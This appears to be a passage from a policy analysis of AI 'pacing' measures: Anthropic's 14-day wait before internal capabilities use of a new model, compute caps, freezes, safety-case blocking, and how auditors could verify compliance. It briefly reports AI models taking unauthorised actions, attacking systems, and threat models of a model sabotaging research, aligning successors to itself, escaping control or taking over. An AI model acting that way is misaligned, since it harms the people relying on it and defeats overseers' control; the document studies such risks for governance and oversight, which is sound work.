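The multiplication also treats all six generations alike, though the later ones may arrive much faster. The next table extends the invented example. Each generation still takes 180 days of work at the human pace, each new model doubles the speed again, and the company always uses the best model that has completed its wait. The figures are days since New finished training.

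| Successor to New | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 52 | 75 | 90 |
| Second | 68 | 82 | 120 | 135 |
| Third | 79 | 100 | 150 | 180 |
| Fourth | 84 | 111 | 173 | 203 |
| Fifth | 87 | 118 | 188 | 225 |
| Sixth | 89 | 124 | 199 | 236 |

With a 14-day wait, the sixth successor arrives 35 days late rather than 42. Later generations take so little time to build that an older model can finish them before the newest one may be used. The second successor, for example, builds the fourth in about 11 days, before the third's wait is over. With a longer wait, this happens in earlier generations. A 60-day wait is more than four times as long as a 14-day one, but it delays the sixth successor by 110 days, only about three times as much.

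The last few rows best support Amodei's argument. Without a wait, the fourth, fifth and sixth successors arrive within ten days of the third. With a 14-day wait they arrive within 24 days, and with a 60-day wait within 49 days. The wait has its largest proportional effect when progress is fastest, which is also when people most need time to see what is happening. But 24 days is very little time to test three models, each of which does research twice as fast as the one before.

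Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, so safety researchers can use New from the first day while capabilities researchers are still using Old. In the invented example, they have the better model to themselves for 14 of the 52 days before the next one arrives. With a 60-day wait and the same exemption, they would have it to themselves for 60 of 75 days. A long wait could help safety research keep up even if it pushed the later dates back only modestly.

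### What the formula leaves out

A company can lose less time by planning around the wait. Old may be nearly as good as New at routine programming but much worse at choosing experiments, so managers can schedule the programming first and leave the choice of experiments until day 15. If Old works at 90% of New's speed on the jobs they pick for the first two weeks, the wait delays progress by 1.4 days instead of 7. The delay is also shorter if the wait overlaps with work that no model can speed up. For example, once the chips are busy pretraining the next model, a better research assistant may not make that run finish any sooner.

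On the other hand, New may be able to do something that Old cannot do at all, such as finding an important new training method without human help. If the next generation depends on that ability, research with Old makes almost no progress, and the delay is nearly as long as the wait. An estimate that uses one average speed for each model does not account for this.

The delay also depends heavily on whether small upgrades have to wait. Suppose Anthropic gets from Old's speed to New's in two equal steps, each making research about 1.4 times as fast. If both upgrades wait 14 days, each wait adds about 4 days, for a total of 8, slightly more than the 7 days added by a single large jump. If neither upgrade is big enough to trigger the rule, there is no delay.

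annawang proposed a separate wait for every checkpoint, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, so the policy covers small upgrades almost continuously. The company can therefore always use a fairly recent checkpoint, and how much progress it loses depends on how much the models improve during the wait.

If the research pace that the best model makes possible doubles every six months, a 14-day wait slows research by about 5%, a 60-day wait by about 21%, and a 90-day wait by about 29%. If the pace doubles every month, the same waits slow research by about 28%, 75% and 88%. The wait would itself lengthen the doubling time, so these losses would not last. Still, a rule that researchers hardly notice in 2026 could slow them severely during a takeoff, when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

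This agrees with the view of elifland and romeo, who think such a lag would help mainly in the long term and expect a limit on research compute to slow progress immediately. Ideally, they would combine the two.

The formula also describes only one company. If Anthropic waits and its rivals do not, the date when any company first reaches a given level can be delayed by no more than Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic has a lead of 20 days and a total delay of 35, it would reach that level 15 days after its rival, and the world would gain 20 days rather than 35. If another company is already ahead, the world gains no time directly. A federal law would remove most of this problem within the United States.

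### What the simulations found

The AI Futures Project has tested waiting periods in a much more detailed model of how automating research changes the rate of AI progress. The model uses a range of values for quantities that are poorly known. Each combination of values gives a different future, so the project reports the median, or middle, result.

Lifland reports results for two milestones. The earlier is full automation of AI research, which the project calls a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The later is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same project's latest takeoff model but looked at the arrival of superintelligence,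 AI far more capable than any person.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not given |

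Lifland gives a single result, 3.5 to 5 months, for waits of 60 to 90 days. The table pairs the lower end of that result with the 60-day wait, which is an assumption.

The delays grow from left to right mainly because the milestones come later, so more generations of models have had to wait by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work than when AI first took over AI research. The growth then slows, with a 14-day wait delaying superintelligence by only about nine days more than it delays the white-collar milestone. This fits the invented example, in which the last few generations arrive so quickly that each wait adds less delay than the one before.

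The simulations also suggest that longer waits have diminishing returns. In Gould and Bostock's simulations, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by about 2.1. Both total delays are modest because the older model keeps working. This may also be why Lifland gives about the same delay to full automation of AI research for a 60-day wait as for a 90-day one.

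Both sets of results come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not confirm each other independently. If that modelling is wrong about how much each new model speeds up research, both will be wrong in the same direction. The invented example gave delays of 35 and 110 days, fairly close to Gould and Bostock's 37 and 126. The match is partly luck, because other round numbers would have given different delays, but it shows that simple assumptions about speed can produce delays of this size without any feature specific to the larger model.

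### The assumptions behind the delays

Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Both assumptions increase the wait's estimated effect. A federal wait is very unlikely to begin in January, and any frontier model that finishes training before the law takes effect can work on its successor immediately. If the law also exempts small upgrades, companies can make some of their later progress without waiting.

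The start date matters a lot because the project expects the first milestone so soon. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues thought AI would probably take over AI research during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. They put the chance of reaching the white-collar milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If they are right, a law that took effect in the autumn of 2027 might come too late to delay the first milestone.

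Lifland's four-week estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the takeoff. But Anthropic could end the experiment after one model, or it could lengthen the wait, in which case the estimate would be too low. Lifland considers the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" as it stands, which seems fair for a measure that delays Anthropic by perhaps four days per model at present.

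The forecasts that provide the starting point are themselves unsettled. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their model had failed to predict METR's result, and the several methods they tried gave quite different dates for the full automation of AI research:

- Extending the trend in how much faster AI makes Anthropic's employees, by their own account, gives mid-2028.
- Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
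- Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if those futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

If AI reached the first milestone in February, a 60-day wait that began in January would still be keeping the first model it covered out of capabilities research. If AI reached it in mid-2028, several generations of models would have waited. The same rule could therefore have a small or a substantial effect on the first milestone, depending on which forecast is closest.

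A still larger disagreement is about work that is hard to grade. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed the project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing whether a method that works in a small experiment will work in a large training run. Developers can check this fairly easily, so AI can learn it from feedback. The other is knowing whether better scores will make a model more useful in the real world, which is much harder to measure.

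In the original model, AI's judgement improves by 3 standard deviations (a measure of spread) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin kept that rate for the first kind of judgement and cut it to 0.5 for the second. This one change moved the forecast for the white-collar milestone by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. That is at least four times the shift Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait.

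ronbodkin's forecast would not necessarily make a wait much less effective in days, since the time a generation takes drops out of the simple formula. The effect could still be smaller for another reason. If each new model is only slightly better at the judgement that limits progress, then Old is nearly as good as New at the work that matters most, and keeping New out for two months costs the company little. A slower takeoff would also give people many extra months whether or not anyone waited.

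Nobody has tested these predictions against a company that observed a waiting period. Anthropic's rule could provide some evidence if the company recorded how fast comparable work went before and after day 15. But if the wait slows progress by only a few days per model, ordinary variation between projects could easily hide the effect. A randomized trial of individual tasks, like METR's small one, would measure the gap between models more cleanly.

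### An extra year or two

In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment. The waiting periods he proposed in November would provide much less. Gould and Bostock's figures of 37 and 126 days are about a tenth and a third of a year, and even the top of Lifland's range, five months, is less than half a year. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two, and they leave open whether a year or two would be enough.

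This conclusion is well supported for the wait but less so for his plan as a whole. Gould and Bostock simulated only the wait. In September he was writing about coordinated pacing across the industry, and another principle in his November essay could hold back an unsafe model for much longer than 90 days. An agency could also extend the wait, and the published simulations stop at 90 days.

Each wait can delay progress by at most its own length, so a one-year delay would take about 26 waits of 14 days, six of 60 or four of 90, even if all research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock's 60-day result gives a rough estimate for a company that keeps working during its waits. If every day of waiting continued to delay superintelligence by 2.1 days, a one-year delay would require each wait to last about 174 days. The true figure is probably higher, because the delay gained per day of waiting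 was already falling between 14 and 60 days. The nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested in August is closer to the wait needed to achieve what Amodei hoped for in September than the 60 to 90 days he now proposes.

Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, and he thought this might be possible by some time between March and September 2027, which leaves even less time for a wait to help. The first model with that ability will already be trained when its own wait begins, so only the waits for earlier models can delay it, by slowing the research that leads to it. If Anthropic trains two frontier models before that one and waits 14 days with each, it delays the dangerous model by less than 28 days, and by about 8 days if the loss per wait is close to the figure from METR's trial.

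A permanent restriction slows progress more than a wait does. One example is a freeze, which elifland and romeo put in the same class of policies as waiting periods. Under a freeze, no company may use a model above a chosen level of capability for AI research, however old the model is. In the invented example, a freeze at Old's level would make every generation take 90 days. Six generations would then take 540 days instead of 89, a delay of about 15 months. The 90-day wait delays the same six generations by less than five months, because companies can eventually use each new model to speed up their research.

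Companies would find a freeze much harder to accept, since they could never use their better models for the work where those models might be most valuable. Limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would also delay the takeoff by about a year, according to an estimate by Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

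## Capping research computing or delaying training instead

A waiting period limits which model researchers may use. Other measures instead restrict their compute or their training schedule. People in the debate often call all of these measures "pacing", and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice. He expects governments to try pacing anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out the details by then.

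| Brake | What it restricts | When it slows research | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining | The start of one training run | When the postponed model would have been ready | Better methods accumulate and go into the later run |
| Cap on research compute | The share of compute spent on capabilities research | Immediately | Companies mislabel research, or their total compute grows |
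| Freeze | Use of any model above a set capability for AI research | When a model first passes the set level | Companies run more copies of the permitted models |
| Safety-based blocking | Training or use of a model without adequate safeguards | When a model fails its assessment | Assessors approve a dangerous model |

### Anthropic's six-week training delay

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation for delaying the next pretraining run from November until at least January. Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it then had. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) lists two further aims, resolving newly recognised security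 concerns and replacing components from outside suppliers. AiSeek is a news aggregator, and neither aim appears in the passage StanislavKrym quotes.

The delay covers pretraining but not the rest of Anthropic's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. Smaller research projects continue, according to AiSeek. Staff can therefore keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models.

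In the AI Futures Project's modelling, delaying a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Two gains partly offset the delay. A run that starts in January can use methods that staff developed in December, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have, and the chips reserved for the run can test ideas in the meantime. Anthropic loses six weeks of using the new model as a research assistant. If that model were as far ahead of its predecessor as Claude Fable 5 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in METR's small trial, the loss would be about 12 days of progress, before subtracting either gain. The loss begins only when the postponed model would have been ready, so if further training of existing models produces dangerous capabilities before then, the delay will not have postponed them.

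The small estimate is consistent with Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" by the standards of the race between companies. A company whose next model is six weeks late may well lose customers to a rival, even if its research has barely slowed.

Such a delay also lets unused methods accumulate. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that China could steal these methods, or that they could spread to other developers, before the company has used them.

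The delay looks better as a security measure, because the weights can't be stolen before they exist and the staff who will guard them have six more weeks to prepare. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the 100 or more employees now moving to safety and security work come from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, which do much of the work of advancing the frontier. Losing them should slow capabilities research directly, and Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't include this effect because it covers only the postponed run.

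Anthropic had taken similar steps a few months earlier. After Claude models took unauthorised actions, it paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. His criticism also applies to the November delay, because Anthropic chose when it began and will decide in January whether enough has improved.

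### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project would limit the share of compute a company may spend on capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The shares for misuse classifiers and for research that does not advance capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%. The remaining 7% is idle.

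Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap would delay the takeoff by about a year, but this assumes a tighter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up something more durable.

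A cap slows research from the first day because an experiment needs chips whether a person or a model designed it. As a rough estimate from the formula that Tadepalli borrows, a company that cuts research compute from 66% of its total to 15% and keeps the same labour would make software progress at about half its former speed. In practice, progress would be slower still because the AI agents that do much of the labour use the same chips, and their capabilities work counts towards the cap. At half speed, a takeoff that would have taken about a year would take about two, so a one-year delay is plausible.

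The effect shrinks as companies buy more chips. Once a company's total compute has grown 4.4-fold, 15% of it is as much as 66% was at the start. If the total tripled every year, that would take about 16 months. The company would still do less research than it would without the cap, but it would run as many experiments as it did before the cap, with better models to design them. A regulator could tighten the limit over time, and Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that the government measure frontier capabilities and adjust the shares of compute accordingly.

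Earlier research gives mixed support for the idea. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and finds that if compute grows half as fast, so does that length. But that result depends on the assumption that better software alone cannot set off runaway progress, which is the case that worries supporters of a cap. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute developers had used to invent 36 pretraining methods found in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that compute caps would be enough on their own. But his figures are for individual methods, and a company with a 15% cap has to fit all its experiments, training runs and research agents into the same allowance. It could still test an idea that needs little compute, but it could test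 fewer ideas in total.

Larsen and Dean define capabilities research much more broadly than Anthropic's 14-day rule appears to. They count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That includes generating or filtering training data and running a model to help with such work. This definition settles many of the cases Anthropic's wording leaves open, but it means some safety projects have to compete with capabilities projects for the same 15%. They admit that many borderline cases remain. A company could also cheat by calling capabilities research something else or by doing it on computers it doesn't report.

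The version in the August proposal by Lifland and colleagues avoids some of this sorting. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company has little reason to secretly do capabilities research if it has to publish the results. This would leave at most 5% for everything else, far stricter than a 15% cap. A law requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers would amount to a temporary pause.

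Where the freed compute goes also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can get compute for extra safety research either by serving customers less or by doing less capabilities research. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk was lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

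This challenges Larsen and Dean, whose illustration gives most of the freed compute to customers. If Gan is right, a company could get nearly all the benefit by moving compute from customers to safety, without delaying capabilities. But Gan's model limits in advance how long any capability may be delayed, so it may understate the value of a long delay. It also depends on safety research turning compute into lower risk fairly reliably, and people who want many years for alignment doubt that it does.

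### A freeze on research models

A freeze permanently bars models above a chosen level of capability from AI research, but companies can still train and sell them. If regulators set the level at today's best model, the freeze applies to the next one, and its effect grows with each generation as the gap widens between the best model and the best one companies may use for research. A level well above today's best model changes nothing until a model exceeds it.

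A freeze keeps the most capable models out of AI research, where they could do the most lasting harm. Lifland and colleagues point out that limiting the models used for this research delays the point when a model could sabotage it or align its successor to itself instead of to people. A waiting period offers this protection only until it ends.

A freeze does not limit how many copies of a permitted model a company can run. As chips get cheaper and models more efficient, researchers can run far more copies, so AI research could keep speeding up, though less than it would with better models. Regulators would also need a measure of capability that companies cannot easily manipulate. Developers normally want high scores, but under a freeze a low score would let them use the model. A company could train a model to be excellent at AI research and mediocre at whatever else the test covers.

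In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that the permitted level might rise over time. Their nine-month proposal raises the level automatically, so it is a long waiting period rather than a freeze.

### Blocking a model until it is safe enough

Amodei's fifth principle would slow only companies whose safeguards have fallen behind, while a cap, a freeze or a fixed wait slows every company, however careful it is. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him calling for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's training delay is a small, voluntary example of such a block.

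Such a rule gives companies a reason to invest in safety, because the work earns them permission to continue. Lifland and colleagues made this argument in August, writing that if outside assessors held every company below a maximum risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, companies might agree to use safer methods that were ten times less efficient. They called this their best guess at the ideal form of regulation, but warned that it would take longer to prepare and might be hard to carry out competently.

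By November, the same organisation was arguing against trying it yet. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) examines a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

One of Westover's objections is that blocking dangerous deployments may act too late. A company that waits until the last moment to stop may find that stopping is harder than it expected. Thieves could also steal dangerous methods that a company has discovered, even if it never deploys a dangerous model. Amodei's version partly avoids this problem because it can also block training, which can prevent the dangerous model from being created. But if research continues while training is blocked, unused methods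 still accumulate, as they do during Anthropic's six-week delay.

Westover's other main objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and he expects that they would end up approving dangerous models. Anthropic's own experience supports him. The company did not foresee its models' attacks on real systems and at first explained them incorrectly, and outside auditors could misjudge models just as badly.

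A fixed cap avoids that judgement, but the 15% figure is not based on any measurement of how dangerous a model is. A company that obeys the cap can still build a dangerous model, only later, and someone must then decide whether to stop it. That may be why Lifland, who prefers a compute cap as the main way to slow progress, also wants the government to have the power to block models.

### Restricting models or restricting compute

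Evan Hubinger of Anthropic took a different view from the AI Futures Project in a LessWrong post in November. He would rather block internal deployment than move compute away from capabilities research. He was writing mostly about a system in which risk assessments decide whether a company may use a model. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, responded on 24 November by comparing caps with waits and freezes as separate policies, without such a system.

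The two sides are therefore partly discussing different things. If access depends on assessments, a model that passes can start work immediately and one that fails stays out, so the slowdown affects the models that look dangerous. Moving compute away from research slows it regardless of which model does the work. If the main worry is that a misaligned model will corrupt its successors, keeping that model out of the research addresses the problem directly, whereas a cap still lets it do research with fewer chips.

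elifland and romeo rate caps as about equally good or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. The difference in timing that they see, with a cap working immediately and a wait mainly later, follows from how the policies work. At present, successive models are close enough that a 14-day wait costs Anthropic perhaps four days per model, while a 15% cap might halve the speed of its software progress. If each new model later makes research several times as fast as the one before, losing access to the newest one will cost much more.

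There is a good reason to combine a waiting period with a cap on research compute, as elifland and romeo would ideally do. A company subject only to a waiting period can make up some of the lost speed by moving more compute into research, while one subject only to a cap can use each better model to get more out of the same chips. A law that included both restrictions would block both workarounds. According to elifland, the two would also depend on much the same audited records of compute.

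The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can assess a model's risk well enough to base the rules on it. If assessments are reliable, Hubinger's approach is better because companies lose time only when a model is dangerous. Otherwise, a fixed limit is safer because it slows companies even when the assessors are wrong. Anthropic's 14-day wait blocks internal use, as Hubinger prefers, but for a fixed time that does not depend on any assessment.

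elifland and romeo consider the choice close enough that people should push for whichever policy is clearly more feasible. At the moment that is probably the waiting period. Amodei has asked Congress for one and Anthropic has adopted a short version, whereas the five principles that Amodei proposes for a federal law do not include a cap on research compute.

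## How outsiders could check that the wait is kept

Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's public releases whether it keeps to the 14-day wait, because the wait can be over before they know the model exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use for at least six weeks, three times the length of the wait, before the company announced it.

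The wait is easier to check than most safety promises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, because they rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. The wait comes fairly close to such a claim. It bars one use of one model for 14 days, so an auditor could check it without judging whether the model was dangerous.

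### The evidence a check needs

An auditor first needs a start date for the wait. Anthropic could use the date training ended, taken from its records, but people can reasonably disagree about when a model is finished, so a more definite event would be better. Under annawang's proposal, the wait begins when the company sends an auditor a hash of the model's weights. The auditor learns nothing about the model from the hash, but can later check that it matches the model staff are using. The hash proves only that the weights existed by the day the auditor received it, and training may have ended earlier. If the wait runs from that day, a company that sends the hash late just has to wait longer.

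The auditor also needs a record of who used the model and for what. Anthropic could simplify the check with a technical block that keeps the new model out of capabilities teams' tools until day 15. The auditor would then test the block and review any exceptions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists access controls, logging and override controls as things a company's own auditors could examine. An outside auditor could start from the internal auditors' work instead of repeating all of it.

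Auditors also need the company to keep its records long enough for them to check. In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether they log all inputs and outputs when their models are used internally, and keep those logs for at least 30 days. Thirty days is just enough for Anthropic's rule. In the invented calendar, the model called New finishes training on 1 March and its wait ends on 14 March, so an auditor would have about two weeks to see the complete record before the first entries expired. Under a 60-day wait, the first entries would expire a month before the wait ended, so a law would have to require longer storage, or auditors would have to review the records during the wait. Anthropic keeps at least some records for much longer than 30 days, since in August it found an attack that one of its models had carried out in January.

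Suppose safety and security staff run 10,000 sessions with the new model during the two weeks. If 1% of these are actually capabilities research, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). At ten minutes per session, a small team could read the sample in 50 hours of work. Finding no breaches in the sample would suggest that they are rare, though it couldn't rule them out.

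The auditor must also know what counts as a breach. Anthropic's wording leaves many cases unclear, but the company could settle most of them by giving the auditor written definitions and a list of exempt projects before the wait begins. Definitions written afterwards would be much less convincing.

### What Anthropic has promised to publish

Anthropic has publicly promised very little of this so far. The updates that Radar Digital mentions could range from a full account to a few sentences of impressions. In his two-sentence statement, Amodei does not promise to publish the date training ended, a summary of how staff used the model, or a list of exceptions. The wait is also still not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, though Amodei hopes to formalise the company's new measures over time.

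Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that details of the company's safety work could help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive, and gives compute and training information as examples. The date a new model finished training could be commercially sensitive because rivals would learn from it that the model exists. But this is only a reason to delay publishing the date, since rivals would learn little from the dates of the wait once Anthropic has released the model.

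In the meantime, Anthropic's answer is to show private information to outsiders who can publish their conclusions.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October, Anthropic announced that it had brought in six METR staff as embedded evaluators. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR's funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

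Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

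These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR from a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. For its November study of how fast Anthropic's research was going, METR had to accept heavy redactions but was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

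The public might need little more than a conclusion about whether Anthropic kept the wait. Stating that Anthropic did not use the model for capabilities research during the 14 days would reveal no technical secrets, and a date does not obviously belong to any of the three categories Сизов mentions. If METR found exceptions, it could publish how many there were and how serious they were without describing the research.

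It is less certain whether METR will make this check. In September, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", and he called them the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. The 14-day wait is such a promise, so it seems to fall within the role he described. But Anthropic announced METR's access six weeks before the wait, and presented that access mainly as a way to assess risk. The two sentences on the wait do not assign anyone to check it. Anthropic could remove the doubt by asking METR to publish a finding on each wait.

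METR has already done work much like reviewing how people used a new model. When it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, its staff went through thousands of log entries, IT之家 reports. METR has also shown that it will correct a misleading impression, as it did when Anthropic publicly said its research speed-up was less than twofold.

Critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

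Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, but giving up the veto answers only part of this criticism. Social ties are less of a problem when evaluators compare dates and records than when they judge whether a model is safe, because a second auditor can repeat the comparison. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access for criticizing the company.

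The federal law Amodei proposes would help by requiring embedded evaluators. In the wording Lifland quotes, they would verify that a company's safety practices and risk controls "operate as described". The law's risk assessments would also produce two dated records for each model, one when training begins and one when internal use begins. But the wait starts when training ends, so the law would need to require a record of that date too.

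### Verified compute disclosures

Larsen and Dean have designed a more systematic check called verified compute allocation disclosures. They intended it mainly for their cap on research compute but also suggest using it to verify waiting periods. A company would log all the work its chips do, sort it into categories, publish the totals and let an outside auditor verify them.

The first step is the log, where each entry records how many GPU-hours a job used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and details that depend on the type of job. The first two columns of the table summarise Larsen and Dean's list, and the third applies that list to a wait.

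| Type of job | Details in the log, besides chip type and time | Use in checking a wait |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started | Shows what an experiment was for and whether an agent launched it |
| Internal use of a model | Account, model, amount of text, usually a transcript, and any research jobs it launched | Shows whether the new model did the work |
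| Customers' use of a model | Account, model, amount of text, usually a transcript, and whether the results feed into training | Shows whether the new model's output went into a later model |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, usually a transcript, and the jobs it watches | Helps to identify exempt safety work |

The links between entries are the most useful part. If an agent running on New starts an experiment on 5 March, the agent's entry gives the model and the date and links to the experiment's entry, which gives the code and data. An auditor who reads both can tell whether a model still in its waiting period worked on a new training method or ran a test for deception, which the rule allows.

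In the second step, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its computing power was idle. It then uses AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities research from everything else. Because Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly, a safety project could count as capabilities research in the log and still be allowed during Anthropic's wait. An auditor of the 14-day rule would need a separate label for these projects.

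The third step is to publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would give the share of compute in each category, the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. The public could not use the compute shares to check a wait, because they do not show which model did the work. But a company could easily add a line for each new model giving the number of hours it had spent on capabilities research before its wait ended, which should be zero.

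In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version would be robust enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. No company has yet adopted the system, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

An error of that size would matter more for a wait than for a cap. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities research might be using 21%, still far below the 66% in the example of a company without a cap. A wait has no such allowance, since any capabilities research with the new model breaks the rule. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6% equals 6,000 chips running for the whole two weeks. The auditor could rule out heavy use of New, but could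 not be sure that nobody had used it to plan a few experiments. For that assurance, the auditor would have to rely more on the technical block and on reading sessions.

Larger parts of the scheme look feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. The methods it describes include human audits and software records that are hard to falsify. Anthropic has proposed similar reporting, though it dropped a planned check of its own compute during METR's autumn study.

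Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the reports where false statements can be punished. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and later moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully themselves, to avoid signing something untrue. Anthropic could likewise include its rule and a report on each wait in its SB 53 framework. A false report there could have legal consequences that a false statement in an essay might not.

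### The White House Accord

The federal government has also asked for outside audits, but not for a waiting period. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

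Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, so it may have little left to do for the first deadline. The second deadline could matter more for the wait. Standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules, could cover access to unreleased models and records of their use. Auditors could use those records to check whether a waiting period was kept.

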